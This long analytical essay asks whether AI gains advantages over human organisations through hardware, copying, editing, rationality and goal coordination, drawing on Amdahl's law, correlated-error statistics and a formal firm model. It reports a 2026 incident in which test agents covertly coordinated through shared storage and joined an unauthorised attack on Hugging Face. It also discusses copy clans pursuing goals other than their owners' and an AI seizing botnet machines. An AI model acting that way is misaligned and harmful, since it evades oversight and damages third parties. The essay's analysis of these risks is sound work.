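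Some of the growth in hardware came from one-off gains. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. Chip factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips, but they can make that switch only once. A Russian news report on Li's figures, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives another example. In Epoch AI's model, replacing Nvidia's H200 chip with its GB300 multiplies the capacity to run agents by eight, but the next step, to the VR200, multiplies it by only about 2.2. When Epoch AI checked the model against an actual AI system, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted output.

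Even fourfold growth a year would still multiply the number of AI workers by about a thousand in five years, whereas the number of human researchers grows by less than 5% a year.

### The same data centre with people in it

Companies own most of this hardware, so they are the first to benefit from it. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Smaller organisations can rent computing power, and falling prices soon let them afford last year's best AI. The main exception is direct conflict, such as in computer security, where *From AGI to ASI* expects cheaper AI to make attackers and defenders both use far more of it, so an organisation with an old model could still lose to an opponent with a new one.

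The paper nevertheless argues that AI will gain much more than people from better hardware. A faster computer speeds up the AI itself, while it only lets people process more data. In a mixed organisation, only the AI's share of the work speeds up.

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. Sotala used the resulting formula, now called Amdahl's law, to show that an AI with vastly more processors might be only modestly faster. The same formula applies equally well to an organisation in which AI takes over part of the work.

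Suppose a job used to take one unit of time. AI takes over a share *p* of it and does that share *s* times faster. People do the rest at their old speed, which takes 1 − *p*. The AI's share now takes *p*/*s*, so the new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*. The speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new time:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1 − *p*). For example, a project might once have taken 100 days, with 90 spent on work that AI can now do and ten on meetings and approvals. If the AI is 1,000 times faster than people, it finishes its 90 days of work in a little over two hours. The project still takes just over ten days, so the speed-up is about 9.9. If the AI were a million times faster, the speed-up would still be slightly below 10.

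| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 51% | 1.85 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 98% | 8.5 | 48 | 50 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Automating one more percent of the work has little effect when about half of it is already automated. Going from 50% to 51% raises the ceiling on the speed-up from 2 to 2.04. Going from 98% to 99% doubles it from 50 to 100, because it halves the work that people still do. But these last steps are valuable only if the AI is very fast. With an AI ten times faster than people, going from 98% to 99% raises the speed-up from 8.5 to 9.2.

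In footnote 21 of their paper, Muehlhauser and Salamon apply this kind of reasoning to the design of AI, arguing that while people still do part of the work, their pace limits how fast the whole can be done. An organisation could therefore automate more of its work for years without becoming dramatically faster, then speed up sharply as the last human steps disappear. For the same reason, an organisation that keeps 2% of its work for people could be far slower than one that automates everything.

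### Doing more in the same time

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on larger problems. He observed that the part of the work that processors can share grows with the problem, while the rest stays about the same.

In the 100-day project, the organisation could keep the original schedule and let the AI work for the full 90 days. At 1,000 times human speed, the AI would do 90,000 days of human work. Engineers who would have designed one engine could compare a thousand designs before choosing one. The result might be much better, and optimisation power depends on results as well as speed.

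This works only if the human part stays the same size. If each of the thousand designs takes a person a day to examine, the checking alone takes 1,000 working days. The organisation could hire more people to check designs in parallel, or have the AI reject all but the best five. The second option is much cheaper, but people then rely on the AI's judgement for the other 995.

Organisations can also drop or hurry some human steps, but they will make more mistakes if those steps were preventing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined the events of the past century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course.

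### Delays that an AI working alone would also face

An AI working alone doesn't have to wait for managers to read its reports, but *From AGI to ASI* points out that even digital researchers have to run experiments and wait for the results. Computers can simulate some experiments faster than they could be run, but nobody can yet simulate living organisms, economies or the weather accurately enough to replace all real tests.

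Sotala noted that if digital researchers designed ever faster computers, their progress would accelerate only until it met some bottleneck, such as the time needed to build the machines.

These delays affect some fields much more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* similarly predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will advance proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030. It adds that this will give people strong reasons to remove the physical bottlenecks, perhaps with help from AI.

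Law causes another kind of delay. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance. Possibly for this reason, a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced the final trial results. An AI that wanted to sell a vaccine legally would have to wait as well. It could avoid the delay by breaking the law, but so could a company, and both would then depend on nobody stopping them. Neither could avoid the time a vaccine takes to produce an immune response.

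Two invented projects show why it matters which kind of delay dominates. Each used to take 100 days, and in each the AI is 1,000 times faster than people at any thinking it takes over:

| | Software project | Laboratory project |
|---|---|---|
| Work that the mixed organisation gives to AI | 95 days | 45 days |
| Decisions that it keeps for people | 5 days | 5 days |
| Experiments that nobody can speed up | none | 50 days |
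| New total for the mixed organisation | 5.1 days | 55.05 days |
| New total for the AI working alone | 0.1 days | 50.05 days |

In the software project, the AI working alone finishes about 50 times sooner than the mixed organisation. In the laboratory project it finishes only about 9% sooner, even though both organisations use people for the same five days. A 9% lead might still be enough to win a race. Sotala calculated that a mind that thinks 10% faster gains more than an extra month of thinking each year, and could outcompete an otherwise equal rival.

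## Theoretical arguments from copying, editing and better reasoning

Because an AI is software, its operator can copy it (duplicability), change it (editability) and perhaps design it to reason better than people do (improved rationality). These properties have little to do with speed. Organisations already copy and change their software, but they can't do the same with their staff.

### Copying a trained worker

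Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds to any input. Training is slow and expensive, but anyone with the finished file can run as many copies as their hardware allows. *From AGI to ASI* adds that an operator can copy an AI's memory along with its code. For current agents, this memory is mostly text, such as the record of a conversation and any notes the agent has saved. A firm could have one agent spend a day working through its accounts, save that agent's state, and start a hundred copies from it. It could also stop them all on Friday and resume them on Monday with nothing lost.

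People take much longer to prepare for work. Sotala noted that most need nearly two or even three decades, and that raising a child in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. Employers pay little of this directly, but they have to recruit and train each employee separately, and they lose the skill when that employee leaves.

Copies still need hardware. Sotala estimated how many an AI could run if it took over other people's computers, as criminals do when they build a botnet. He assumed that the AI could seize 350,000 machines, the size of the largest botnet in the studies he cited, and that each machine was 100 times as powerful as a typical one in 2012. If a mind needed 10¹³ operations a second, the botnet could run about 12,000 copies, roughly the staff of a fairly large company. If a mind needed 10²⁵ operations a second, the top of his range, the botnet couldn't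 run one.

Organisations can also run copies of an AI legally. Developers of the leading models usually keep the weights private and sell access, so a company can rent a thousand copies without having the weights. Any organisation that can pay can therefore benefit from copying, at least for work that the AI can do, but copying gives none of them a lasting lead because their competitors can rent just as many copies.

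### What CVS copied and what it could not

Muehlhauser and Salamon partly anticipated Benthall's objection in a footnote. They wrote that something similar to copying an AI was already happening with business processes that run on software. When the pharmacy chain CVS improved its system for ordering prescriptions, it could copy the improvement to more than 4,000 stores and benefit immediately. (Benthall's own CVS example, in the discussion under his post, was about mining customer data.)

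According to slides by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, 27% of prescriptions ran into a problem under the old process, and 16% of customers were disappointed when they came to collect their medicine. Staff began the safety review about an hour before pick-up and checked the customer's insurance after that, when the customer was no longer there to answer questions. The new process put the insurance check near the start. CVS built this order into its software, so every store complied. Customer satisfaction rose from 76 to 86 for waiting times and from 86 to 91 for the pharmacy overall.

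In CIO's *IT investments that matter*, Andrew McAfee and Brynjolfsson concluded from cases like this that a company can build a better way of working into software and grow with unprecedented speed. But its rivals can spread their own improvements the same way, so the company may not stay ahead for long.

The footnote weakens the case against Benthall a good deal, because CVS didn't need AI to copy a procedure exactly or have to persuade each store's staff to adopt it. Copying is an advantage of software in general, which organisations have had for decades.

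Organisations can't copy everything they know. CVS copied the order in which its pharmacists did things, but a new store still needed somebody who could look at a prescription and sense that the dose was odd for that patient. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, because people who have it can't fully put it into words. They pass it on mainly through practice and example, one learner at a time.

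AI can let an organisation copy some of this tacit skill. A model trained on millions of past prescriptions might learn to detect odd doses even if nobody could write down the rule. The chain could then install the model in every store, much as it introduced the new order of steps. The organisation could copy its skills much more fully than in 2012, but it would also depend more on AI and less on its staff.

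Exact copying spreads mistakes just as well. If CVS had put the steps in a worse order, every store would have followed that too.

### How many opinions a thousand copies have

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. This matters a great deal when people want many opinions on one question, but it doesn't matter much when the copies are doing separate jobs, such as answering different letters.

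Suppose *n* judges each estimate the same quantity. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *r*, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the average estimate is then:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the errors were unrelated, *m* judges would give a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent judgements:

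effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 copies and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so even a million copies would count as only about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
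| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The same formula applies to people, whose errors are also correlated if they had the same teachers or read the same newspapers.

### Measured correlations

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human readers had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. A majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time if the errors had been independent. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors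 had been independent.

Human panels did better. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, depending on the set of questions, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison somewhat favours people, because human readers also set the standard for a correct answer. The panel members also worked alone, whereas colleagues discuss questions and may talk one another into the same mistake. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

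A larger panel adds almost nothing. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave similar questions to 32 models and found that they were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes. On a different measure, estimating how human opinion was divided on each question, the same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people.

Even a panel with few effective votes can be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judges that checks product information in online shops. The average correlation between judges was 0.36, which gives about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel still outperformed every member. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so using another family helped more than rewriting the instructions.

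Better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies. This may be because strong models avoid the easy mistakes, so their remaining mistakes are on questions that mislead nearly all of them.

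Models agreed even more often on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the group could have reached that score with a reliable way of recognising the right answer.

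Some fields have such a test. A proof checker can verify a mathematical proof, and a programmer can run new code to see whether it works. The group then needs only one member to succeed, and the 999 failures use up little besides computing time. The ceiling of 1/*r* doesn't apply to this kind of search, though copies that all try the same approach still waste effort. Copying should therefore help AI most where answers are easy to check, and much less in politics or business strategy, where nobody may know for years which advice was right.

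Organisations that adopt AI can have the same weakness. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that used language models to rank applicants for the same job. Each firm picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of this overlap is reasonable, because some applicants are unsuitable. But a good applicant gets fewer separate chances from 20 firms that rely on similar models than from 20 firms with different recruiters.

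### Similar ideas and the case for variety

For open-ended questions, which have no single right answer, the concern is that models will all have the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked models 100 such questions, 50 times each. They measured the similarity of the answers by converting each one to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Unrelated answers usually scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

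In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied that this was the wrong comparison. Two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. "Time is a river" and "time is a thief" are different metaphors, but pairs like this typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72. Part of the effect remained after this correction, since the original pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. There is also no matching set of human answers. About 80% of the models' metaphors for time in the new study involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity and might do so nearly as often.

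In their reply, Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether better instructions could restore variety. They reworded their request in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five versions raised the measured diversity of answers across 15 models. The most common idea also became less dominant. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could have been chance.

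Instructions seem to help less with errors of judgement. Kohli reworded the question, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' choices more random, and the effective number of judges stayed at about 2.2 each time. *Disentangling Topology and Diversity in Multi-Agent LLMs for Multilingual Low-Resource Emotion Detection* (2026) offers the likely explanation that different prompts may only vary the output around shared errors. Training the agents differently changes their weights, so it may change the errors themselves.

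Choosing models that make different mistakes can help too. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, but their mistakes were less like those of the other members. Diversity on one measure rose by 25% to 56%, while the panels' accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

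Another method is to give agents different information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on AI forecasters, reports that agents with different evidence avoid herding and revise their views more substantially than agents that all see the same evidence. Organisations get some of this variety without trying, because a salesperson and an engineer learn different things at work. Copies of an AI could also learn different things if their operator gave them different tools and jobs.

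The benefit of variety also depends on the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compared the scores of models from three developers. On a molecule-design task, the correlations between models ranged from −0.45 to −0.20, so one model tended to do well where another did badly, but on a route-planning task they ranged from 0.38 to 0.50. In *CuriousTogether* (2026), groups of varied agents improved on a single agent by 53% to 68% on tasks where their answers naturally diverged, but by only 2% to 4% on factual questions with fixed answers.

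For numerical estimates, the second result follows from the fact that the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. If the truth is 10 and two agents answer 8 and 12, each has a squared error of 4, but their average is exactly right. If they answer 12 and 14, their squared errors average 10 and the variance of their answers is 1, so the group's squared error is 9. *CuriousTogether* concludes that varied agents always outperform a single one, but the formula guarantees only that they outperform their average member. In the second example, the agent that answered 12 has a squared error of 4, which is lower than the group's.

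Variety can therefore reduce the weakness of copies, but so far it has not removed it. An organisation that includes people may have an advantage here, provided those people don't all get their opinions from the same AI.

### Editing an AI and reorganising a company

In 2012, Sotala described how a mind that could read and rewrite its own code might make thousands or even millions of copies of itself, change each one slightly, test them for a long time and delete those that had not improved. An organisation can't experiment like this on its staff. It can try a new procedure in a few branches, but it can't run the same branch a thousand times from the same starting point.

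Better code can speed up computation more than better hardware. Sotala gives the example of a standard production planning problem, which computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. But companies do production planning, and any manufacturer could buy the improved software. In that case, human organisations benefited from the editability of software without any AI that could edit itself.

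Language models are harder to edit than ordinary programs. Their behaviour comes from billions of weights that no programmer wrote, so there is usually no line of code to correct. Developers instead train the model further on examples of what they want. This changes many weights at once and can weaken other abilities or change behaviour the developers meant to leave alone. Researchers can also alter weights directly to replace a single fact, such as who runs a company. The model may then name the new chief executive correctly but still answer related questions as if the old one were in charge.

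The written instructions a model receives at the start of a task are the easiest thing to edit. An operator can change them for every copy in seconds and change them back if the result is worse. But the weights stay the same, so new instructions won't reliably add an ability the model lacks or remove a deep-seated error.

Sotala recognised that most of the advantages he listed depended on minds being easy to understand and modify. If intelligence rests on a compact theory, a mind could improve itself by applying that theory. If it consists of many separate tricks, progress might be slow. Current models complicate this distinction, because nobody understands their workings well enough to redesign them from theory, yet developers have improved them quickly by changing how they are trained and measuring the results.

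Copies can also learn from one another. During training, a computer works out how to adjust each of a model's weights slightly so that the model would have done better on an example. *From AGI to ASI* explains that identical copies can average these adjustments and share them. A thousand copies could practise on a thousand different problems, and each would end up with what all of them had learned. Human employees, by contrast, have to explain what they learn to colleagues, who may misunderstand or ignore it.

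A model can still draw the wrong conclusion from shared records, though. *From AGI to ASI* cautions that watching another agent's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them. Suppose a doctor gives a strong drug only to patients who look very ill, but the record leaves out how they looked. Patients who got the drug die more often than those who didn't, so a model that learns from the record, without knowing why the doctor chose the drug, may conclude that the drug is dangerous.

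A model's weights usually stay fixed once it is in ordinary use. Agents save what they learn as notes, which other copies can load. Loading notes is quicker than training a colleague but has some of the same limits, since a note contains only what a person or an AI put into words.

Whoever controls an AI model's weights, at present usually a company, gets most of the benefit of editing them. A firm that develops its own model can retrain it, while a firm that rents one can change the instructions and perhaps pay for some extra training. An AI without access to its own weights can't edit them. Being able to edit AI is therefore an advantage it has over human staff, but not over organisations unless an AI gains control of its own development.

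In 2010, James Bach put forward an early version of Benthall's view, arguing that AGI would make organisations more powerful without changing what kind of thing they are. Sotala replied that organisations can't design new mental modules or share skills as digital minds could. This objection holds for their members' brains, but much less for organisations that can order new software, such as an image-recognition system that detects defects no inspector would notice, and install it in every factory.

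### The rational agent of 2012

Muehlhauser and Salamon contrasted *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks, with Homer Simpson, who they thought was a better model of real people. A rational agent would stick to its diet and follow the best plan, however tedious. They expected that programmers could make many kinds of AI vastly more rational than humans.

In the theory they relied on, an agent assigns a probability to each possible outcome and updates it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. For each available action, the agent multiplies the probability of each outcome by its utility and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total. For example, if one plan has a 50% chance of earning 100 and another is certain to earn 40, an agent that cares only about average earnings picks the first, which earns 50 on average.

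AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run, follows this recipe. But *From AGI to ASI* notes that a more specialised system, such as a large neural network, may do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests. The theory describes a limit, not how close any particular AI will get to it.

People fall short of this ideal. In Sotala's example, someone who has to predict how much a company will grow in five years may unconsciously answer an easier question about how fast it has grown so far. People may also believe whatever makes them popular or persuasive. Some errors, including overconfidence, are less common among people who score higher on intelligence tests, which suggests that limited brainpower is partly to blame and that a more powerful mind might avoid such errors.

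### Biases of language models

Developers trained the leading AI systems of 2026 to predict text, most of it written by people, and then to give answers that people or automatic tests rated highly. They did not build the systems by writing down the rules of rational choice. The systems do not need to believe flattering things about themselves to find allies, but they make other systematic errors.

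For example, Kohli had the nine models choose the better of two responses, labelled A and B, in random order. All nine tended to favour A, even though their instructions warned against this. In the sentence test, when all nine models were wrong, about half of their errors were finding a contradiction where the human majority had seen none.

When Kohli told the models to reason step by step on that test, the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 72.0% to 69.2%, and the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46. Step-by-step reasoning helps a great deal in mathematics and programming, so this result probably has more to do with judging ambiguous sentences than with reasoning in general.

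AI judges can also overrate models that resemble them. Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers and found that it gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistakes itself. An organisation that uses one copy of a model to check another may therefore catch fewer errors than it expects.

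These findings show that greater ability hasn't automatically made AI the unbiased reasoner described in the 2012 argument, though they don't show that AI is less rational than people overall.

### How organisations correct mistakes

Organisations don't need rational members to make fairly good decisions. An accountant may be careless, but an auditor checks the books. A scientist may want a drug to work, but in a blinded trial neither the doctors nor the patients know who received it. Courts hear both sides because each has a reason to leave things out. These procedures separate people who might be biased from the decisions their bias would affect.

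Sotala wrote that procedures such as peer review help against bias, but that organisations also create their own biases, such as groupthink, in which members suppress their doubts to preserve agreement. A small faction may also take over an organisation for its own purposes. Comparing AI with a single biased human is therefore too easy a test, though comparing it with an organisation that always follows its own rules would be too hard.

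The same procedures work on AI. To counter the preference for answer A, an operator can show each pair twice in opposite orders and accept a verdict only if it stays the same. Software can do this every time, so an AI working alone can use the procedure as easily as a company can. But it does little to catch a mistake that the AI makes in both orders.

When copies share mistakes like that, adding one person can help more than adding many copies. If the errors of 1,000 copies have a correlation of 0.3, the copies are worth 3.33 independent judgements, and another 1,000 would add less than 0.01. Adding one person who is as accurate as a single copy, and whose errors are unrelated to the AI's, would raise the total to 4.33. The organisation would have to give that person's opinion about 23% of the weight, because it would have almost no effect in a simple vote of 1,001.

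The person's advantage shrinks if the AI is much more accurate. If the person's errors have ten times the variance of a copy's, the organisation can raise the total by at most 0.1. People's errors may also stop being independent once they consult the same models before deciding. Kohli left open whether mixed panels of people and AI would do better than panels of AI alone.

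## Theoretical arguments from shared goals and coordination costs

Of the advantages on Muehlhauser and Salamon's list, goal coordination seems the hardest for organisations to acquire. A company can rent faster computers and install better software, but it has no way to hire only people who fully share its goals.

Coordination costs are one reason why companies stop growing. In 1933 the economist Frank Knight pointed out that the chance of monopoly profits gives every firm a strong reason to keep expanding, yet no firm has taken over the whole economy. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) collect economists' explanations for this. Most concern the difficulty of getting many people to work together, and Hadfield and Koh say these obstacles seem intrinsic to humans but not to AI.

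### Why organisations stop growing

Employees' interests differ from their employer's. Suppose the members of a firm share its profits equally, and one of them could earn the firm an extra $100 by working an hour longer. That member would get $10 in a firm of ten people, but only ten cents in a firm of 1,000. The firm can reward people for their own work instead, but then it has to pay supervisors to measure that work, and the supervisors need supervision too. Measurement is hardest when people make something together. If ten engineers design an engine, nobody can tell exactly how much each contributed.

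Members also have to keep one another informed. In a group of *n* people, each can pair up with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so the number of possible links is:

links = n(n − 1) / 2

A group of ten people contains 45 pairs, and a group of 1,000 contains 499,500. If every pair talked for one minute a week, each person would spend nine minutes a week talking in the group of ten and nearly 17 hours in the group of 1,000.

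A firm can avoid some of these costs by buying from other firms. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm stops growing when it would cost more to organise another piece of work internally than to buy it on the market.

### What hierarchy saves and what it loses

Hierarchy removes most of the links between people. If everyone except the head has exactly one manager, 1,000 people need only 999 links. With ten subordinates for each manager, a firm with 1,000 ordinary workers needs 100 junior managers, ten senior managers and a head.

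The drawback is that information has to pass through more people. In this firm, something a worker notices takes three steps to reach the head. If 90% of what matters survives each step, the head learns about 73% of it. If the head's instructions lose as much on the way down, only about 53% survives the round trip. The economist Oliver Williamson used cumulative losses of this kind in 1967 to explain why hierarchies can't have many layers.

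Managers may also leave information out on purpose, for example to hide a failure that would hurt their careers. Information technology reduces accidental losses of information more than deliberate omissions. A head office can read every shop's sales directly from a database, but the database doesn't show why a manager recommended closing one of them.

### Copy clans and the AI chief executive

Muehlhauser and Salamon used the term "copy clan" for a set of copies or near-copies of an AI. They argued that a clan whose members share goals avoids some of the coordination problems that limit people. A clan with a hundred times the money can also run a hundred times as many copies, which helps if the copies can work in parallel, whereas a person whose pay rises a hundredfold can't work a hundred times as many hours a day.

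A copy that cares only about the clan's goal has no reason to shirk or hide bad news, though other copies may still need to check its work for mistakes. It can also hand over its complete working record, whereas a person would have to write a summary.

However, a clan of copies has as many possible links between members as a human team of the same size. If 1,000 copies each wrote 10,000 words a day and read everything the others wrote, they would read about 10 billion words a day in total. Like a human team, a large clan would therefore need to limit who reads what, though it could grow much larger than a human team before this became a problem.

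According to *From AGI to ASI*, fast communication could also let AI collectives centralise more decisions. An AI chief executive might be able to "talk" to every employee in a fairly literal sense, so the organisation would need fewer layers of management. If 10,000 employees each wrote a 500-word report every week, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 333 hours to read one week's reports, while current models could read them quickly.

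A human chief executive could have an AI read the reports too, but would then rely on a summary that leaves things out. An AI chief executive would avoid this loss, but it would still have to deal with the private interests of any human employees, who can hide a failure from an AI as they can from a human manager.

Muehlhauser and Salamon recognised that a person or an organisation might control a copy clan and benefit from its work. An organisation may therefore be able to achieve goal coordination by giving work to copies rather than changing what its staff want.

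### Whether copies share goals

Copies of a model with identical weights can still have different goals. If a buyer and a seller both used the same model to negotiate a price, the two copies would work against each other. Inside a single firm, an agent told to cut costs and an agent told to improve safety may compete for budget, as human departments do. Telling both to serve the firm as a whole would help, but they could still disagree if they had seen different evidence.

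Copying an AI system can create a conflict if its goal refers to itself. For example, two copies that each have the goal of keeping themselves running are rivals when there is only enough hardware for one. This conflict does not arise if the goal is to cure a disease, because either copy's success would achieve the goal of both.

A clan of AI copies may also share a goal that differs from its owner's. Hadfield and Koh compare training an AI with writing an employment contract, because neither the developer nor the employer can specify everything they want in advance. As a result, nobody can be sure what an AI agent is trying to achieve. If every copy has the same wrong goal, the copies may cooperate perfectly with one another but badly with the people who run the organisation.

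In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) argues that organising a group is work in its own right, and that in groups of AI agents this work can lead to goals beyond the tasks that users assigned, such as keeping the group going. He suggests that one agent under human direction could keep a project's records and assign tasks to the other agents, which would avoid some of the work of coordinating independent agents.

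*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) describes a case from July 2026 in which agents pursued a common aim other than the one they were given. During tests of hacking ability, about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board. They posted 70,000 messages, organised around false beliefs about how the test would be marked. About 700 of the agents then joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

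The copy-clan argument is therefore strongest for copies that have the same goal about the outside world and keep it when they get different jobs. Being copies makes this easier, but their developers and operators still have to make it happen.

### A model of human and AI firms

Imas and colleagues turn these ideas into a mathematical model in which people and AI copies form competing firms. A firm's competence is how good its members are at the work itself. Its coordination score measures how well they keep working together as the firm grows. In the main example, a firm with *m* members produces:

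output per member = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(k − 1)

Here *L* is competence and *k* is the members' average coordination score. The middle term represents the gains from dividing up the work, which come quickly and then level off. The last term shrinks as the firm grows if *k* is below 1, so output per member reaches a peak and then falls. The peak comes at:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − k) − 1

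| Average coordination score | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16.5 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Competence doesn't appear in the second formula, so if an AI became twice as good at every task, its firms would produce twice as much at any given size, but the best size would stay the same.

People's one advantage in the model is that they can make up for one another's weaknesses. In the example, coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and writers score the reverse. The model combines a firm's average scores using the harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. A firm made up only of coders therefore has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. With equal numbers of coders and writers, both averages are 5, and so is the firm's competence. An AI that scored 3 for both skills would be more competent than any of these people alone, but less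 competent than the team.

Better coordination can outweigh this advantage. In one simulation, the AI has a competence of 4, and a copy costs as much as the lowest wage people will accept. The human specialists have a coordination score of 0.75. When the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms, and the number of employed specialists falls from twelve to zero.

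### When AI-only firms win and when people stay

Imas and colleagues prove that every firm will be AI-only if the best firm has a finite size that fits the market and three other conditions hold:

- An AI copy costs no more than the lowest wage that anyone will accept.
- The AI is better than every person at every skill, including coordination.
- A firm's output depends only on its size and its members' average abilities, and rises with each skill.

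Replacing a person with a copy then always increases output without increasing costs. AI-only firms can also win under weaker conditions, as in the simulation. But if AI costs more than people, being better at everything isn't enough, because a copy that does twice as much work as a person for three times the price produces less for the money.

Some firms will employ people if a copy of an AI costs at least as much as the lowest wage people will accept, and if some firm that includes people can produce more per member than the best AI-only firm. Whether these people work alongside AI depends on what each is good at. Suppose people score 2 and 1 on two skills, AI scores 1 and 2, and both coordinate equally well. Either group alone has a competence of 1.33, while an equal mixture has 1.5. Mixed firms therefore produce 12.5% more per member, and if people and copies cost the same, every firm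 in the model will be mixed.

In another example, people and AI have the same skills but people coordinate much better. Adding AI to a human firm lowers the average coordination score without adding new skills, so people and AI work in separate firms.

For a version with many tasks and one type of worker, Imas and colleagues derive an exact condition. Provided that the gains from mixing people and AI diminish steadily, and that the best firms are small enough for the market and the supply of workers, no firm employs people exactly when:

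R + (k_H − k_A) × ln(1 + m_A) ≤ w / c

*R* is a person's productivity divided by the AI's, on the task where people compare best with it. The coordination scores of people and AI are *k_H* and *k_A*, and *m_A* is the best size for an AI-only firm. On the right, *w* is the lowest wage people will accept and *c* is the cost of a copy.

In the paper's example, AI is twice as productive at every task, so *R* is 0.5. People have a coordination score of 0.95 and will work for 0.6 of the cost of a copy. The gains from dividing up the work are smaller than before, so the best AI-only size is 0.5/(1 − k_A) − 1. If the AI's coordination score is 0.80, this size is 1.5 and the left side is 0.5 + 0.15 × ln 2.5, or about 0.64, which is more than 0.6, so people still have jobs. If the score rises to 0.90, the best size is 4 and the left side falls to about 0.58. This is below 0.6, so people lose their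 jobs even though they still coordinate better than the AI.

### What the averages and the threshold leave out

The model is less useful for judging leaders because it averages coordination scores across a firm's members. One person among 1,000 members contributes 0.1% of the average, whether that person is a clerk or the chief executive. But a chief executive can redirect everyone's work with one decision, so the model may undervalue a few people who direct a large AI workforce. It also doesn't show who controls an AI-only firm, which people could still own.

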